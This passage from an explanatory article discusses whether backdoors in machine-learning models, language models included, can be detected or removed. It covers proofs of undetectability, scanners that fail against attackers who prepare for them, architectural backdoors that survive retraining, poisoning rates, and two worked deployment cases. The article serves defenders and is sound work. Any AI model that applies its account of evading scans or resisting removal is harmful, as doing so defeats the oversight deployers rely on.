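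If the number of possible training examples is infinite, the answer is no. For any detector, some combination of clean data and attack reduces it to guessing. This remains true even if the detector also has the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data. If there are K possible examples, the training set must contain at least about

√(β·K·ln(1/(2α)))

examples before a detector can keep its error rate below α. Here β sets how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap. Black-and-white images of 28×28 pixels have K = 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the training set would need more than 10¹¹⁶ images. For CIFAR-10, whose actual training set has 50,000 images, the figure is 10³⁶⁹⁷. Among the datasets in the paper, only a small table of flower measurements has a requirement in the tens.

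These numbers overstate an inspector's difficulty because the theorem requires the detector to handle every possible distribution, including clean data that resemble no real photographs. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific settings. A detector given an exact description of the poisoned data can do better than guessing from a single training example.

Every practical scanner has to assume something about the attack, and a clean result covers only attacks that fit that assumption. An inspector should therefore report, for example, "no single-target patch covering up to 5% of the image" instead of "no backdoor".

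### Why access still matters

The cryptographic proofs require an attacker who can do more than poison data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If this training teaches the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, it can teach a defender's model the same rule. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule. It also follows that the attacker can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

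Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of numbers. With an easy rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. With a hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The result concerns reconstructing a rule, not detecting a backdoor, and the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which are usually unavailable. Kaneko also tried getting them from PICCOLO's trigger search. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, took more samples for three to eight, and mostly failed when ten strings had to appear together.

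The proofs and their conditions compare as follows:

| Result | What the inspector has | Models covered | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, undetectable by queries | Queries | Any classifier | The finished model |
| The same paper, undetectable with weights | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random features | The random numbers used in training |
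| Bogdanov and colleagues, statistically undetectable | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet three conditions | The random first layer |
| Pichler and colleagues, no universal detector | Weights and clean samples | Any model, if one detector must handle every attack | Part of the training data |
| Kaneko, reconstruction is possible | Weights and trigger examples | Models backdoored only through poisoned labels | Labels |

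A supplier who delivers a finished model can control everything in the last column, so Kaneko's result offers no protection against a dishonest supplier. It is more useful when an honest supplier has trained on public data that someone else poisoned.

The weights are still worth having in both cases. It has been proved that any classifier can hide a backdoor from an inspector who can only query it. The known proofs for inspectors who have the weights cover only special kinds of network, and tampering may leave traces in the weights, such as the edited neurons that AI agents spotted in Microsoft's research.

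### Attackers who prepare for the scan

An attacker who knows which scanner an inspector will use can often defeat it. Khilar's search for trigger tokens, for example, failed on every model built to evade it. Pichler and colleagues argue that tests should assume the attacker knows the scanner, because an attacker can adapt to a published defence, while the defender doesn't know the attack in advance.

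The scanner in the earlier example catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, so a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to 1 in 785. If half of the attackers have prepared for the scanner and it misses all of their models, the chance falls only to 1 in 169. If every attacker has prepared, the chance is about 1 in 95, slightly higher than before the scan. An inspector can make preparation harder by using several scanners that rely on different evidence and not telling the supplier which ones.

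A scan of the weights can also miss a backdoor in the architecture, the fixed layout of a network's operations. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reset all of a network's weights and retrained it on clean photographs. An architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary one worked less than 2% of the time. In a user study by the same researchers, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part.

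It is unclear how common such backdoors are. A scanner from the security company Protect AI has reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, and some look like architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues treat these as suspicious but unconfirmed because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

An inspector can reduce this risk by rebuilding the network from a trusted copy of its published code and loading only the weights. This would leave out a branch that someone added to the downloaded file. It would not help if the published code already contained a backdoor, or if a tampered compiler inserted one later.

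### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A deployer who can't rule out a backdoor might try to remove it anyway, most obviously by further training, but the evidence that this works is poor. Microsoft notes that Anthropic found a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors from its sleeper agents. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same but ordinary gradient-based training doesn't change its weights. A deployer would probably notice that training wasn't changing the model, but the backdoor would remain.

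Reese and colleagues conclude from TrojAI that completely removing a trojan is an unsolved problem, even after defenders have found it. The programme's methods could reduce the threat, but defenders could not be certain afterwards that the model was clean. Removing a trojan precisely, without damaging normal performance, also remains an open problem.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach, which they compare to washing one's hands without checking for germs. The idea comes from earlier work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits, and it gives wrong answers for a random 15% of questions, including 27 + 45. The user can avoid that question:

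1. Pick a random number, such as 61.
2. Ask for 27 + 61, which gives 88.
3. Ask for 45 − 61, which gives −16, or 84 when the program counts in hundreds.
4. Ask for 88 + 84, which gives 172, or 72 after dropping the first digit.

All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly 72.

One method can remove even backdoors that nobody could detect, and it needs only queries to the model. It sends random inputs related to the input of interest and combines the answers. An attacker who has corrupted the model's answer for one chosen input gains little, because the method doesn't rely on that answer.

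The main limitation is that the correct answers must follow a fairly simple rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows such a rule for deciding whether a program is secure. The basic method for linear functions also loses accuracy. With n input numbers, the model's error on most inputs must be 20n times smaller than the error the user will accept. If a model estimates house prices from 50 numbers, guaranteeing estimates to within $1,000 would require the model to be within $1 on most houses. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real models.

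Adding random noise to each input and averaging the outputs is simpler and applies more widely. The 2022 paper proves that this neutralises backdoors whose triggers change the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The 2024 paper adds that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for a chosen input and all the inputs near it, so that averaging still gives the wrong answer.

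### Checking where the model came from

Provenance checks establish who released a model and whether the file has changed since. A deployer can compare a file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match rules out a swapped file, but the model could still contain a backdoor inserted before the developer computed the hash.

A valid signature can also come from an attacker. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a June 2026 attack in which hackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with supply-chain integrity signatures. These were ordinary packages, but stolen credentials would let an attacker sign a backdoored model in the same way.

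The deployer also has to make sure that the check happens. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes four major coding agents that let users lock a plugin to a reviewed version. The agents requested that version but never verified that the files they received matched it.

A supplier could offer stronger evidence by proving mathematically that it followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this option in their 2022 paper, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The customer would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training, since tampering with them is enough to plant the white-box backdoor. This approach works only if the customer can specify the whole procedure, which a customer paying for the supplier's expertise usually can't.

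### Living with a possible backdoor

Scanning inputs while the model is in use, with tools such as STRIP or TRIM, can stop an attack through a backdoor that every earlier scan missed. But these tools also rely on assumptions about the trigger, and their false alarms take up time. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining provenance checks, runtime filters, monitoring and a team that tests the model by attacking it.

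Limits on what a model may do don't depend on finding the trigger. A model without access to a payment system can't send money, whatever its input contains. This reasoning supports such limits more than experiments do, and the case is strongest for agents. Trent notes that coding agents inherit the privileges of the developer who runs them and recommends treating them as untrusted code.

The remaining option is to refuse the model. This makes sense when a single triggered failure would be intolerable and the deployer can't limit the damage. It helps only if the alternative is more trustworthy, because another supplier's model may have a backdoor too.

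### Case one: a downloaded coding model

Suppose a software company wants to use an open-weight coding model as an agent on its own code. The company has the model's weights but not its training data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and model files can let an attacker run commands on a user's machine. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* explains that the trigger can be the codebase a file belongs to. It also cites a study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 were enough to plant a working backdoor.

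The company could proceed as follows:

1. Download the model from the developer's own account, compare the hash, and rebuild the network from trusted code. If the uploader is anonymous or the hash doesn't match, refuse the model.
2. Run Microsoft's scanner with its test for insecure code. If the developer fine-tuned a public model, compare the weights with the original. BAIT would add little, because insecure code has no fixed wording.
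3. Give the model the same 200 programming tasks in the company's real codebase and in a copy with the names and comments changed. If 15% of the programs are vulnerable in the copy and 60% in the original, the codebase itself may be the trigger.
4. Run the agent on an isolated machine without production passwords or open internet access. Have a person and an independent code checker review every change.

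Nobody has measured how well the third step works, but it takes little effort and tests the inputs that matter most to the company. It can still miss a trigger that neither version contains, such as a future date.

If the model passes, the company should let it propose changes but not merge or release them. The scans justify that much trust because the fourth step limits the damage if the scans are wrong. The company should not use the model at all for a login system or an encryption library, where one vulnerability that reviewers miss could expose every customer, unless it has much stronger evidence about how the developer trained the model.

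### Case two: an API that returns only text

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to read customers' emails and decide on refunds. The supplier's API returns only text, and the supplier has refused to provide anything more. Customers write the input, so anyone who knows the trigger can send it.

The shop can check particular phrases, or try a long list of tokens if it can make millions of queries. Neither test is much use against a dishonest supplier. A model that answers "approve" or "refuse" is a classifier, so Goldwasser and colleagues' result on query access applies. The supplier could also change the model after the scan.

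The other options are also weak. The shop has no file to hash and no weights to retrain. It could remove unusual words with ONION, but a trigger that reads naturally would get through. Goldwasser and colleagues' later removal method needs only queries, but it doesn't apply to free text.

The shop should therefore not let the model decide on refunds, but it can still use the model to extract the order number and draft a reply. An ordinary program can then check that the order belongs to the sender, is still within the return period and hasn't already been refunded. Staff should approve each reply before it goes out, along with any refund above a fixed amount.

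If the shop caps automatic refunds at $50 each and 200 a day, a backdoor could cost it at most $10,000 a day in refunds. That limit holds even if the supplier replaces the model. If the shop can't afford that loss, it should lower the cap or have staff approve every refund.
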